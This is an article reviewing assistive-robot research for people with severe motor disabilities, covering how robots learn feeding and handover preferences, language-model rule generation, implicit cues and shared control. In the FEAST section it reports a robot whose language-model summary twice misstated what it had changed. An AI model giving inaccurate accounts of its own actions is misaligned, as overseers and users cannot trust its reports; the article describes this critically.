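Fourteen university students then used all three methods to teach a Jaco arm how to hand them a marker, a cup or a spoon, and a small social robot how to gesture. On average, they ranked CMA-ES-IG first. They found it easier to use than CMA-ES, but not significantly easier than information gain. To compare three handovers, the students watched each one for nine seconds, then ranked them by dragging boxes across a screen. This would be much more burdensome for someone with a severe motor disability.

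### Three ways of asking people with paralysis

The Pittsburgh researchers tested the burden with ten adults whose arms were partially or completely paralyzed, from causes such as spinal cord injury, ALS and stroke. The participants watched videos of a Stretch robot fetching things in a wheelchair-accessible kitchen. A hidden operator controlled the arm, while the robot drove and made announcements by itself. Each person then expressed their preferences about speed, distance and announcements in three ways, in varying order.

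| Method | Average time | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 4 min 10 s | Chose a level for each setting in seven situations |
| Pairwise comparison | Stopped at 30 min | Completed about 41 of 153 comparisons |
| Free speech or text | 6 min 16 s | Commented on each phase of the task, in 4 to 226 words |

Free comments scored lower than pairwise comparison on every measure of workload. They took about two minutes longer than the questionnaire, but people found them less mentally and physically demanding. Average effort and frustration were slightly higher than for the questionnaire because of one person who had just done the pairwise comparisons and was exhausted.

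Comparing every pair would be far too slow. At about 44 seconds each, all 153 comparisons would have taken nearly two hours. But the study did not test an active method. At the same pace, nine well-chosen comparisons would take about six and a half minutes, roughly as long as free comments, and five would be quicker than the questionnaire. The researchers say that even active methods demand too much of these users. Their experiment does not show this, though it may be true once errors and changing situations increase the number of comparisons needed.

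The questionnaire also did well, and for three settings it may be all a designer needs. The researchers argue that free comments avoid the need to write a new questionnaire for every new skill or situation. People can also mention things nobody thought to ask about, though the software can act only on settings the robot already has.

### From a remark to a rule

A comment such as "that scared me" leaves unclear which setting to change, and when. In pilot tests, language models made serious logical errors when they turned such comments directly into rules. The researchers therefore added a step based on the Occupational Therapy Practice Framework, which therapists use to describe a person's abilities, values and surroundings.

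For each phase of the task, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash processes the user's comments together with their diagnosis and equipment, and sorts this information into the framework's categories. If someone dislikes having the robot on their left because it feels unsafe, the model files this under the person's values and beliefs, not under muscle weakness. For each setting, it then writes a default and any exceptions, with a reason for each. The robot might stop at a medium distance by default, for example, but stay further away when it approaches from the side because the user feels crowded there.

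The model then turns these statements into one decision tree per setting, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a value such as "slow". The software repeats the whole process ten times, and a second model, GPT-5.1, picks the best-formed set of trees. It checks that each question is about one observable fact, that the branches are distinct and that every path ends in a valid setting. If no set is perfect, a person has to review the sets. These checks cover only the form of the trees, so a well-formed tree that set a fast robot speed for a nervous user would pass.

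Two experts traced all 42 of the model's statements into the trees and found every one correctly represented. Three occupational therapists reviewed both the model's reasoning and the finished rules, and judged the rules safe and true to what the participants had said. But they found some misused terms in the reasoning and noted, for example, that the robot would talk less as the user got used to it only if the user asked. The participants mostly agreed that the rules suited them and said they would be willing to use the robot.

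But people approved these rules before the robot had followed any of them. The researchers also could not compare the results with those of the other two methods, partly because nobody had finished the pairwise comparisons. The software handled minor recognition errors caused by mildly slurred speech, but the researchers did not test it with anyone who could neither speak clearly nor type.

### Corrections during a movement

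Some preferences are easier to state while the robot is moving. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BRIDGE, which lets people change a robot's position, speed or force by speaking to it. The robot pauses after each remark while a language model works out the change, and replies with a short confirmation or question. On average, the changed movement starts 1.7 seconds after the person stops speaking.

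"Go slower" halves the speed, and no single remark can change a value by more than a factor of three. If the remark mentions a body part, the effect fades with distance $d$ from it. When the user asks for an increase by a factor of $k$, the robot multiplies its speed or force by

$$1 + (k - 1)\,e^{-d^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is 7 centimetres. If someone asks for twice the pressure at the wrist, the robot presses twice as hard there, 1.6 times as hard 7 centimetres away and only 1.14 times as hard at 14 centimetres.

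Eighteen people aged 74 to 90 had a robot scratch their arm, feed them applesauce and wipe their forearm. They compared BRIDGE with a version that obeyed silently and another that paused but ignored them. All of them preferred BRIDGE, though one thought the confirmations could become annoying over time. BRIDGE asked for clarification after 17 percent of remarks, and everyone welcomed that.

The most important result came from the version that ignored people's requests. When people asked it to move the scratching to a marked spot, they could see that it had failed, and at least three-quarters of their success ratings were 2 or lower out of 7. When they asked it to wipe with more or less force, at least three-quarters of the ratings were 5 or higher, although nothing had changed, and some people said they had felt a difference.

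A user who says "that's better" may therefore be responding to a change that never happened. Software that counted such remarks as evidence could assign high confidence to a preference without good reason. The robot's measurements can show whether the force changed, but not whether the user likes it.

### Requests as bounded edits

*FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) presents a robot that helps with eating, drinking and mouth wiping, and that users can adjust in their own words. The researchers first showed staged videos to 21 people who need help with eating and asked what they would want. Two of the 21 were community researchers, members of the research team who have the disabilities concerned.

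The participants made 46 types of request, and often wanted opposite things. One wanted the robot to move as fast as possible until it got close to their head, while another had a breathing tube in their neck and needed to eat slowly. By the researchers' count, FEAST can meet 36 of the 46 types, compared with 17 and 15 for two earlier systems. They designed FEAST around the list, so this lead is to be expected. None of the three systems could respond to eye gaze or learn a user's preferences over time.

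FEAST stores each skill as a behaviour tree, a branching plan whose steps have named settings. The tree for picking up a bite, for instance, has a speed of low, medium or high, a wait of 5 to 100 seconds before the robot continues by itself, and a choice of whether to ask for confirmation. A request changes the tree in four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, turns the user's words into changes to particular steps or settings.
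2. Ordinary code checks that those steps and settings exist, and returns any errors to the model, up to three times.
3. A safety check rejects any value outside its permitted range. The model can add only three kinds of step: a pause, a wait for a gesture, or a retreat from positions that the researchers have tested.
4. The model writes a short summary of what has changed and what the software refused to change.

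The model can still misinterpret the request, but it can't create a new movement. Users can also ask for a setting's current value, why the robot just did something, or what it would do in another situation. The model answers using the current trees and logs of the robot's actions, camera detections and safety checks.

Users can also define their own signals by describing a head or face gesture and recording a few examples of making it and not making it. The model then writes a program to detect the gesture. The researchers tested this with three non-disabled people whose movement they had restricted. Detectors with personalised settings scored 0.90 on an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, compared with 0.63 without them.

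### Six meals at home

The two community researchers used FEAST in their own homes over five days in January 2025. One has multiple sclerosis and limited use of their limbs. The other has a spinal cord injury between C4 and C6 and can barely move his head and neck, so the robot had to put the food inside his mouth. After a practice meal, each had three meals with the robot: one alone, one while watching television and one with company.

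Both people finished their food or ate until they were full. On average across meals, the robot picked up 89 percent of bites and delivered 93 percent. Researchers had to step in 18 times, often because of a network fault, and answered 20 questions. During one meal the arm fell after giving a drink, and a similar fault made the researchers abandon an additional meal.

The right settings depended on the social situation. The robot was between the woman with multiple sclerosis and her companion, who sat to her right, so she told it to move back after every bite. The man sat opposite his companion and sometimes forgot that the robot was there. He did not want talking to trigger a drink, so he defined a new signal, holding his mouth open for five seconds.

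Some requests went wrong. The woman wanted to press a button to end a sip, but the software applied this to bites and wipes too. It took five requests and two questions to get the settings she wanted. The man asked the robot to stop showing confirmation pages, but the software received "top show" instead of "stop showing" and did the reverse. He rephrased the request, and it worked. The summaries helped them both notice these errors.

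A robot's summary can also be wrong. In a separate test of FEAST, an occupational therapist told the robot to deliver bites without waiting for a signal. The robot reported twice that it would, but it had only removed a confirmation page. The therapist discovered the mistake by asking directly whether the robot still needed to see an open mouth.

The permitted ranges caused a different problem. The woman asked the robot to bring everything as close to her mouth as possible, and it stopped at its limit of 7 centimetres. She needed it closer, so a researcher lowered the limit to 6. At her social meal, she set the robot to wait 100 seconds before continuing, but she still watched the countdown during the conversation. She said she would choose a much longer wait next time, but 100 seconds is the maximum that Jenamani and colleagues give for this kind of timer. The distance limit protects her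 face, which is a good reason not to let her change it by asking, but it is harder to see why she shouldn't be able to set a longer wait.

Both users rated FEAST above their human caregivers for control and independence, and the man said it took him less effort to tell the robot what he wanted. They had helped design it for more than two years, so a newcomer might find it harder. Even the woman thought restating all her preferences for each new setting could be too much work. She suggested describing the setting once and letting the robot propose a starting point, but FEAST can't yet do this because it doesn't learn from people's choices at earlier meals.

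## Learning preferences from observed behaviour

Answering questions, phrasing remarks and restating settings all take effort. But people at a meal also show what they want without trying. They chew, talk, look at the plate or turn towards the fork, and an attentive caregiver uses these cues to decide when to offer the next bite. Software that could also use these cues would learn some preferences without extra effort from the user.

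Newman argues that such behaviour can also be better evidence of preferences than answers to questions. Someone comparing two videos of a robot is judging an imagined situation, and may want something else when a robot is actually feeding them. Answers given beforehand also don't reflect changes in preference during the task.

Many robots learn preferences from people who push the robot's arm or demonstrate a task by hand, which people with severe motor disabilities cannot do. A caregiver could do either, but the robot would then learn the caregiver's way of doing things. Users can usually still provide some mixture of eye, head, jaw and face movements, speech, and corrections made through the interface they use to control the robot.

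### When to offer the next bite

Feeding robots usually require the user to signal for every bite, for example by pressing a button or opening their mouth. A robot on a timer needs no signal, but it may offer the next bite while the user is still chewing.

In *Human-Robot Commensality*, Ondras, Anwar and colleagues (2022) tried to use the behaviour of everyone at the table to predict when a robot should offer a bite. They filmed 30 groups of three people without mobility limitations eating together, then trained a neural network, SoNNET, to predict from six seconds of gaze, speech and posture whether a diner was about to lift some food. It scored 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

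But a person with a high spinal cord injury sits much more still than the people in those recordings, so the network's predictions could easily be wrong for them. Ondras and colleagues therefore built a version that uses little information about the user beyond how many bites they have had and how long ago the last one was, and takes the rest of its input from the two companions. This version scored 0.66, so companions' behaviour helps predict when a person wants to eat, but less than that person's own behaviour does.

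In a test with ten groups of three, a robot fed one person in each group, who had agreed to keep their upper body still. These diners preferred having SoNNET predict when to offer a bite over using a timer or opening their mouth as a signal. When they rated each method separately, however, their ratings of SoNNET and mouth opening did not clearly differ. A user who wanted to eat while their friends were deep in conversation could do little to change SoNNET's prediction.

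*WAFFLE* takes the opposite approach and measures only the user. A motion sensor on a pair of glasses picks up head movement and chewing, and a microphone against the throat picks up swallowing and speech. The software works in four steps, which it repeats twice a second:

1. It takes the last second of data from the microphone and from the motion sensor's three axes.
2. It splits that second in half and calculates six statistics, such as the average and the range, for each signal in each half. This gives 48 numbers.
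3. A small neural network turns these numbers into $\hat{y}$, the predicted number of seconds until the next bite.
4. The robot moves towards the mouth if $\hat{y} \le \tau$ and stops if it is higher.

The user sets the assertiveness threshold, $\tau$, on a scale from 1 to 5 that corresponds to 4 to 8 seconds. If the network predicts a bite in 5 seconds, the robot keeps approaching when $\tau$ is 6 seconds and waits when it is 4 seconds.

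The predictions were off by an average of 2.83 seconds, compared with 3.25 seconds for guessing the average time. Predictions this rough are still usable because the robot stops soon after the user starts chewing or talking again.

The training data came from 14 people without motor impairments, strapped into a wheelchair to limit their movement. Six controlled the robot's approach with a button. For the other eight, a hidden researcher pressed the button, following rules such as waiting while the diner talked. The network therefore learned partly from the researcher's idea of good timing, which may have differed from the diner's.

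Fifteen other people without motor impairments then compared three ways of timing bites: WAFFLE, a 45-second timer and opening the mouth. With each method, they took three bites while eating alone and three while eating in company. The table shows the share who found the timing appropriate.

| Method | Alone | In company |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | 53% | 87% |
| Opening the mouth | 100% | 73% |
| WAFFLE | 100% | 87% |

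When people ate in company, WAFFLE did no better than the timer, and only two more people approved of it than of the mouth-opening method. The timer did badly when people ate alone because its 45-second interval was too long, and all 15 people called it late. A shorter interval might have done better, but it still would not have adjusted for how long each food takes to chew. WAFFLE's main advantage is that it suited both situations without changing its settings. Thirteen of the 15 ranked it first overall, but by then they knew which method was which.

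The man with the spinal cord injury and the woman with multiple sclerosis who had used FEAST at home also tried WAFFLE there, on the same robot. Each had six bites alone and six in company. Both found the timing appropriate throughout, although the woman called it slightly early in company. He used the least assertive setting and she chose the most assertive, but he never tried another, so their preferences may differ less than this suggests. The test shows that people with severe impairments can use WAFFLE. Because neither participant compared it with another method, the test doesn't show that such users would be better off with it than with a signal of their own.

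### Mouths that open for other reasons

When someone is eating alone, an open mouth is a fairly clear request for food, but in conversation people also open their mouths to speak and laugh. One participant in the WAFFLE study thought the camera had mistaken speech for a request.

Requiring a longer or wider mouth opening reduces such errors, which is why a FEAST user chose to hold his mouth open for five seconds to ask for a drink. But turning to a robot and holding your mouth open is awkward in the middle of a conversation. Some of the awkwardness in these studies came from the robot asking aloud for the gesture before each bite. Ondras and colleagues think their robot's spoken prompt explains why mouth opening distracted diners most, so a silent robot might have distracted them less.

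The error can also be dangerous. For *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service*, six people with disabilities imagined eating out with a robot. One wanted it to detect laughter so that it would not make her choke. A robot that only checks for an open mouth could offer her food while she is laughing. She also suggested that the robot watch when her friends took a bite, so that she could eat along with them. SoNNET uses a similar idea, but tracks companions' gaze, speech and posture instead of their bites.

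WAFFLE's throat microphone does not pick up other people's voices. This protects their privacy, but the software cannot detect when a companion is talking. The woman in the home test tells her caregivers to feed her while a companion is speaking, whereas a participant in the laboratory wanted the robot to wait until the companion had finished. WAFFLE brings food to either of them when they sit quietly and listen, and changing the assertiveness threshold cannot fix that.

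### What gaze and joystick movements reveal

People often look at an object before they reach for it. Joystick input shows which way the user wants the robot's hand to move now, while a glance may show where they want it to end up. Software that calculates a probability for each possible goal could treat both as evidence.

In *HARMONIC*, Newman, Aronson and colleagues (2018) recorded 24 people steering a fork on a robot arm towards one of three marshmallows. The dataset covers 480 attempts and about five hours of control, with four levels of software assistance. It includes video of both eyes, the joystick commands and the robot arm's position. Muscle sensors on the forearm produced data in only about a fifth of the attempts.

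Newman later examined the attempts without assistance and found five recurring patterns:

- **Exploration:** the eyes move around the scene while the joystick is still.
- **Pursuit:** the eyes follow the robot's hand as it moves.
- **Correction:** while steering, the person glances away from one point and back again. These glances can reveal the goal.
- **Mode switch:** the person changes which movements the joystick controls.
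- **Toggle:** the person taps the joystick in short, quick bursts.

Neural networks recognised these patterns better than chance. The best one used gaze and joystick data together, but one that used only joystick data did almost as well. When Newman tested networks on people whose data they had not trained on, accuracy varied widely from person to person.

Newman takes this as evidence that robots need continual personalisation. It is good evidence that a model of the average user will misread some people, and probably more so if they steer with a chin stick or have drooping eyelids. It is weaker evidence that personalisation must be continual, because the recordings compare different people on a single occasion and do not show how one person's behaviour changes over months.

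### Starting from the average and learning from corrections

A robot that has no information about a new user will make many mistakes, and one that relies on a model of the average user may keep making the same ones. *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Newman, Paxton and colleagues, 2024) combines the two approaches in a method called BLR-HAC. A large neural network first learns from many simulated people with different preferences. Its output supplies the starting weights for a much simpler linear model, which then adapts to the individual user. Updating the linear model takes so little computing that the robot does not have to pause while it learns.

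In their example, a person hands over dishes one at a time and the robot puts each in a dishwasher. If it chooses the wrong place, the person moves the dish. The linear model gives each location $l$ a probability $p_l$, based on features of the dish such as its colour. In the standard form of this kind of learning, called online logistic regression, each correction changes the weights like this:

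$$w_l \leftarrow w_l + \eta\,(y_l - p_l)\,\phi$$

Here $\phi$ lists the features of the dish, $y_l$ is 1 for the location the person chose and 0 for the others, and $\eta$ sets how fast the model learns.

Suppose the model gives a blue mug a 70 percent chance of belonging on the top rack and a 30 percent chance of belonging on the bottom, and the user moves it to the bottom. If "blue" is the only feature and $\eta$ is 1, the weight for the bottom rises by 0.7 and the weight for the top falls by 0.7. The next blue dish then has a 63 percent chance of belonging on the bottom, so one correction is enough to change what the robot does.

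In simulations, BLR-HAC started out more accurate than linear models without its pretraining. It adapted about as well as a large network that was continually retrained, using a fraction of the computation. BLR-HAC performed best immediately after the simulated people changed their preferences, though in the largest task the retrained network then recovered faster.

The simulated people corrected every mistake, which takes no effort in a simulation. A person who cannot lift the mug would have to correct the robot another way, such as by saying "bottom rack" or picking a location with a switch. Someone who is tired might let a wrong placement stand, and software that took this as approval would learn the wrong preference. A good starting point matters more when the user makes fewer corrections, but the simulation provides one only if its people resemble the real user.

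### Implicit control

*Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2026) makes a general case for implicit control, in which the robot acts by itself but adjusts what it does according to cues in the user's natural behaviour rather than commands. The paper recommends this for tasks that are burdensome or that depend on the user's comfort, provided there are natural cues that are easy to interpret.

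Two examples are WAFFLE and CRAFTT. CRAFTT, a feeding system from Imperial College London, adjusts how the robot approaches the user. A camera records small changes in the user's facial expression, head movement and gaze, and the software compares them with that person's baseline to estimate discomfort. It then changes the arm's speed and how close it stops to the user, balancing comfort against efficiency and the physical effort of reaching the food. Twenty-six people without impairments compared CRAFTT with a version that did not adapt.

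Gupta and colleagues analysed what participants in both studies said. All 11 people who commented on workload said the adaptive system reduced it. Of those who talked about whether the robot responded to them, 11 of 15 in the WAFFLE study and 13 of 15 in the CRAFTT study described feeling in control. CRAFTT also suited people with opposite tastes. One participant liked that it was faster and another that it was slower. One liked that it came closer and another that it stopped further away.

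These findings are limited because one person coded the comments from each study, some of the researchers had helped build the systems, and only two of the 43 participants had motor impairments. Gupta and colleagues suggest that disabled users may still feel in control of a somewhat unreliable robot because their alternative is often to depend on a caregiver. That may be true, but the lack of a better option is a poor reason to give someone a less reliable robot.

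Gupta and colleagues define the sense of control as the user's perception that their behaviour influences the robot. This perception can be false, as it was for the older adults who felt a wiping robot change its force when it had not. Under implicit control, the software keeps control authority over each movement, even if the user feels in control.

### Knowing what the robot responds to

Participants in the CRAFTT study did not know that one version was adapting to them, which was a sensible design for an experiment. Many preferred that version but could not explain why, and one described the preference as a "gut feeling". Gupta and colleagues see this as a sign that the system is intuitive.

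In daily use, it would be a serious problem if people did not know that the robot responds to their face, because they could not agree to this, refuse it or correct it. If the software mistook a squint for discomfort and began stopping the fork too far away, the user would not know what to change. One participant felt able to stop the robot by reacting to it, but CRAFTT adjusts speed and distance, which is not the same as obeying a stop command. Someone who relied on it to stop could get hurt.

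The WAFFLE participants were better informed because they had practised pausing the robot by talking, chewing and moving their heads before the study. But once people know the cues, they start to use them as commands. One person noted that the only way to delay a bite was to talk or chew, or pretend to. Another felt obliged to stay "unnaturally still" to be fed. Telling people what the robot responds to therefore makes their behaviour less natural and removes some of the promised ease.

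That drawback seems acceptable, because a user who knows the cues can at least pretend to chew instead of having to put up with what the robot does. The robot could also report when a cue has changed its behaviour and let the user switch off individual cues. Gupta and colleagues suggest combining implicit control with an explicit safety override.

Users may also object to some inferences. Participants in the social dining study wanted the robot to notice how they were doing, but not to work out their diagnoses. One said his companions could tell when he was tired because he was less excited in conversation or his hand shook more. A robot could offer him more help when his hand shook without inferring the cause.

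### Spasms, fatigue and changed expressions

Natural cues are easy to interpret only if the user's body produces them in the usual way. WAFFLE pauses when the head moves a lot, so a spasm could stop the fork halfway, which would be irritating but fairly safe. The training data came from people without motor impairments, so the network had few examples from which to learn to distinguish a spasm from a deliberate turn of the head. The same sensors might one day detect spasms or choking, according to *WAFFLE*, but the present system was not built to do so.

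Fatigue is harder to recognise because it can look like readiness. Someone who is resting between bites or is already full is not chewing, talking or moving much, and WAFFLE treats that as a good time to bring food. A tired person may also chew more weakly, and the sensors sometimes missed chewing even in the laboratory.

Facial expressions do not always show what a person feels. Parkinson's disease often makes the face less expressive, which could hide discomfort. ALS can weaken the facial muscles and cause bouts of laughing or crying that do not match the person's feelings. CRAFTT's personal baseline should help with differences that stay constant, but not with these bouts or with changes in the face as the disease progresses. If the software mistook evening tiredness for stress, it might stop the fork further away when the user had the least strength to lean forward.

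In the laboratory, some people opened their mouths in anticipation as the spoon approached, which made WAFFLE stop by mistake. For the home test, the researchers made the robot complete its approach once it was within 5 centimetres of the mouth. This fixed the unwanted stops, but turning away or starting to speak would no longer pause the fork over the last few centimetres. FEAST's other safety features stayed in place.

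One WAFFLE participant proposed that the user open their mouth to start the fork's approach, after which the wearable sensors could only slow or stop it. If the system missed a cue, the fork could still arrive too early, but sitting still to rest would no longer bring food, and a spasm would usually cause no more than a pause.

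## How much control users want to keep

Designers usually judge assistance by how often it succeeds, how long it takes and how much effort it saves. In two studies by a group in Pittsburgh, software assistance did better than a joystick on all three measures, yet 12 of the 22 participants preferred the joystick.

### Popcorn and a drink, with and without help

In the newer study, *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users*, 12 people used a Kinova arm for two kitchen tasks. In the drinking task, they opened a cabinet, took out a cup, filled it, brought it to their face and put it down. Making popcorn took ten steps, from dispensing the kernels to closing the microwave.

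With the joystick alone, participants moved the arm by switching between four modes. With assistance, they steered the arm roughly into place until a camera on its wrist found a printed tag on the object. A circle then appeared on a touchscreen, and tapping it started an automatic movement, such as grasping a cabinet handle. Participants decided when the software took over, but not how it moved the arm.

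| | Joystick | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the cabinet | 39% | 100% |
| Poured the kernels | 78% | 100% |
| Picked up the lid | 65% | 88% |
| Placed the lid | 57% | 67% |
| Opened the microwave | 100% | 83% |
| Median workload, drinking task (0–100) | 40.4 | 22.5 |
| Median workload, popcorn task (0–100) | 50.4 | 24.6 |

The cabinet was hard because its door swings in an arc, so participants had to coordinate moving the hand with turning the wrist. Several participants avoided the wrist mode, and the door bounced back. Assistance did worse on the microwave partly because two participants got impatient and interrupted the software while it was lining up with the button.

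Six people preferred assistance, five preferred the joystick and one liked both. Those who chose assistance said it took less thought and effort, and that it would help with repetitive tasks or on days when they were tired. Those who chose the joystick liked the control and flexibility, and some found it more reliable because the software occasionally failed to find a path. Several wanted to "beat" the software by finishing faster.

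Participants in the trial always used assistance first, so they had already practised the tasks when they used the joystick alone. This probably narrowed the gap in performance and may also have made the joystick more appealing than it would be to a newcomer. The researchers had originally randomised the order within a single six-hour session, but the session exhausted the first five participants, and the researchers excluded their data.

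All 12 participants were also new to robotic arms, and their wish to beat the software may fade after a year of regular use. One participant expected to want the automatic actions once the novelty had worn off, for example when getting a guest a drink. The arm stood on a table instead of a wheelchair, so participants could not reposition themselves to see the gripper better, which probably hindered them most when they were steering. Only three of the 12 had severe difficulty with self-care, while about half had mild difficulty or none.

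A split of six to five among 12 people cannot show which method is more popular. But nearly half of the participants did not want assistance as their main method, even though it roughly halved the workload and opened a cabinet that most joystick attempts failed to open.

### Help on request

The group's earlier study, by Styler and colleagues, also offered help on request. They recruited ten power wheelchair users at the 2023 National Veterans Wheelchair Games, a sports event in Portland, Oregon. Participants made popcorn once with automatic actions and once with the joystick. After that, they could hand over control whenever they liked. An investigator sat beside them, openly standing in for the software, and moved the arm with a game controller.

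The joystick took 940 seconds on average and 165 mode changes, compared with 328 seconds and 17 mode changes for the automatic actions. Seven of the ten people still preferred the joystick, the other three preferred help on request, and nobody chose the automatic actions.

Seven of the ten participants asked for help at some point. Three of them could not see well enough, because the arm was in the way or distances were hard to judge. The others were tired, had given up after several tries, had tangled the arm or did not want to spill the kernels. No single step prompted most of the requests, so automating one step would not have met most of them. The requests also varied in size, from "close" to "get the lid and put it on the jug".

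Four of the seven also asked for information, such as whether the lid was centred over the jug. This kind of help leaves every movement to the user. The group later tested lights and sounds that signalled how close the gripper was to its target. Power wheelchair users' favourite was a light that went from white to yellow to red, then to green when the arm was in position.

Wording also mattered. When an investigator told one man he could say "robot takeover", he answered, "I'm not a coward." Styler and colleagues warn that words such as "help" and "takeover" could put people off using assistance, but the wording is easy to change.

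This group was even less typical of the people who need robotic arms. The Games attract competitive people, and eight of the ten could drink from a cup by themselves. Their median score on a questionnaire about arm and hand function was 83 out of 128, compared with 5 for people who own a robotic arm. One participant thought a friend with a higher injury might benefit more from the automatic actions.

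### Older evidence from arms and wheelchairs

People with much less arm function have also been satisfied with manual control. Kim, Hazlett and colleagues (2010), in *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, studied ten people with neck injuries between C3 and C7, most of whom could not grasp any of the test objects unaided. The participants used UCF-MANUS, a Manus arm to which researchers at the University of Central Florida had added cameras and touch sensors. For three weeks, one group clicked on objects in a video image for the arm to fetch, while the other commanded each movement.

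The automatic group was faster and needed fewer commands, but the manual group rated the device's effect on their lives slightly higher, with an average of 2.19 against 2.00 on a scale from −3 to 3. Both groups were small, and Kim and colleagues report no significance test for the difference. On the self-esteem part of the scale, the automatic group scored higher, at 1.90 against 1.70.

In the automatic group, people who needed more clicks were much less satisfied (a correlation of −0.9), while in the manual group the link was weak (−0.3). People seem to forgive their own clumsiness more readily than a machine's, though correlations from so few people are unreliable. If the pattern is real, a mediocre automatic mode could easily leave users less satisfied than having none, even if it is faster than manual control.

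Smart wheelchairs, which use sensors to avoid obstacles, can help some users more than others by sharing the steering. *Evaluation of an intelligent wheelchair system for older adults with cognitive impairments* (How, Wang and Mihailidis, 2013) summarises a test of a chair called CARMEN by 18 adults with disabilities, most of them older. In one mode the chair only prevented collisions, and in the other it shared the steering. Everyone finished the course with shared steering, but some could not finish without it. Shared steering was also generally more efficient, except for people with high cognitive ability, who may have fought the assistance.

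Hephaestus, another smart wheelchair, steered around obstacles or stopped before them. Its testers included three people with cerebral palsy and one with post-polio syndrome. The disabled testers preferred having its help, even though it slowed them down and did not prevent every collision. Speed can therefore mislead designers about how much control users want, because some people prefer the slower option, whether that means keeping control or accepting help.

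### Why speed and success are not enough

If a robot's reward function counts only success and speed, and help improves both, the best setting is always as much help as possible, however the user weighs the two. Even a robot that learned those weights exactly would never offer the user manual control. This reward function is misspecified, meaning that it leaves out something the user values, in this case control, so a robot that maximises it perfectly can still act against the user's wishes.

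The assistance game allows for a better reward, because the reward can depend on who does what. Let $x$ be the user's share of control, from 0 to 1, and suppose that fetching a cup takes $20 + 60x^2$ seconds. If having full control is worth as much to the user as saving $v$ seconds, the robot should minimise

$$20 + 60x^2 - vx$$

which gives $x = v/120$, up to a maximum of 1.

| Worth of full control, $v$ | Best share for the user | Time taken |
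|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0 | 20 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 0.5 | 35 seconds |
| 120 seconds or more | 1 | 80 seconds |

A robot whose reward function leaves out $v$ would treat all three users like the first. The numbers are invented, and the intermediate answer depends on the shape of the curve. If each extra bit of control added the same amount of time, the best share would nearly always be all or nothing.

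Nobody knows $v$ for a real person, and it probably changes with the task and the day. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) therefore leave the user's cost function unspecified and let the user do the optimising. Their 17 participants, four of whom had spinal cord injuries, steered an arm towards objects while software blended in its own commands. Between attempts they could ask for "more" or "less" help. An operator then adjusted the confidence level at which the software began to help, the level at which it took its maximum share of control, and the size of that share. If someone asked for more and then for less, the next adjustments were half as big.

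Each person tuned the help for two tasks, for a total of 34 rounds. In seven rounds, the person settled on a setting that was slower than the maximum help, which they had already tried. Gopinath and colleagues take this as a sign that people were not simply minimising time. This is weak evidence by itself, because with three attempts at each setting, chance could produce about seven slower results even if the two settings were equally fast.

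The changes between tasks are more convincing. The uninjured participants reduced the help in the second round, although their performance got worse, while those with spinal cord injuries increased it and got faster. Only four participants had spinal cord injuries, but they are the people the method is for, whereas the uninjured volunteers are the ones researchers find easiest to recruit.

### Measuring control, setting it or varying it

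A designer who wants the reward function to put a value on control needs a way to measure it. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, studied the sense of agency, the feeling that one's own actions are causing what happens. In their study, 24 volunteers from a university pool steered a robot arm while the software's share of control was 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. As the software's share rose, the arm took shorter paths, but people agreed less with statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm".

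Collier and colleagues propose measuring the angle between the direction the user commands and the direction the arm moves, which software can calculate during the movement. If the user pushes right and the software adds an equal movement downward, the angle is 45 degrees. Larger angles were associated with a weaker sense of agency, so a robot could reduce its help whenever the angle stayed large.

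This could work against people who can give only a few control signals. The study's participants had a three-axis joystick, which covered every direction the task needed. Someone whose joystick is in a mode that cannot move the arm down might be glad to have the software do it, but the measure would count that help as a loss of control.

Another remedy is to let users set the level of help, and in the second part of the study participants had a dial for this. In about 54 percent of attempts, the average setting was at or near one half. People chose nearly full help in about 20 percent and no help in 5 percent. But the dial started at one half every time, and participants left it alone during the movement in two-thirds of attempts. Many people may have accepted the default, in which case the designer who sets it is choosing the level of help for many users.

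Turning a dial while steering is also hard, even for people with two working hands. Setting the level between tasks, as Gopinath and colleagues did, is more realistic for someone who uses a chin stick or a single switch. Tuning took ten minutes on average, which seems reasonable if the user doesn't have to repeat it every morning.

With variable autonomy, the software changes the level of help to suit the context, such as a difficult grasp or a tired user. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a study of household robots, recommends studying how such changes affect people's sense of control and how physically disabled people feel about them. A trainer can also vary the help. How and colleagues describe a smart wheelchair for children with disabilities, in which trainers reduced the assistance as the children improved. In one test, three of the four children learned to use at least three driving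 skills independently. A person with ALS would usually need more help over time instead.

The difficulty is knowing when to change it. Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation*, compared how eight people with spinal cord injuries and 12 uninjured people steered a robot arm, looking for performance measures that could be used to trigger the software's help. Software that took over whenever progress was slow would have overruled some of the veterans in Portland, who turned down help when they were progressing slowly.

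Software could offer more help when it detects that the user is struggling, and change the level of assistance only if the user accepts. One participant in a feeding study similarly suggested that the robot should work automatically until it fails to pick up the food, and then ask what to do. The best arrangement for most users is probably a level that they set in advance and can change with one command, plus occasional offers of more help. A measure of lost control could help decide when to make an offer, but it is too crude to set the level by itself.

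### The case for handing over more

Steering a robotic arm uses time and strength that a person might rather spend on something else. The strongest evidence comes from people with very little movement. One participant in the feeding study *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) already had access to a Kinova arm and estimated that picking up one piece of fruit and bringing it to his mouth would take him 45 minutes. The study's robot took about a minute and a half.

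Ten people with mobility impairments ate fruit with that robot. In the version where the robot had the least autonomy, they chose the angle at which the fork entered the food, the angle at which it reached them, and when it arrived. In other versions the software made one of these choices, sometimes with a deliberate error. The robot always carried out the movements itself, so the study did not test steering by hand.

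Ratings did not differ significantly between the levels of autonomy, and letting the software make one of the three choices did not noticeably reduce the effort. Averaged across all the versions, the six people with the greatest impairments gave higher ratings than the other four, which suggests that they valued the robot more, not necessarily that they wanted more autonomy.

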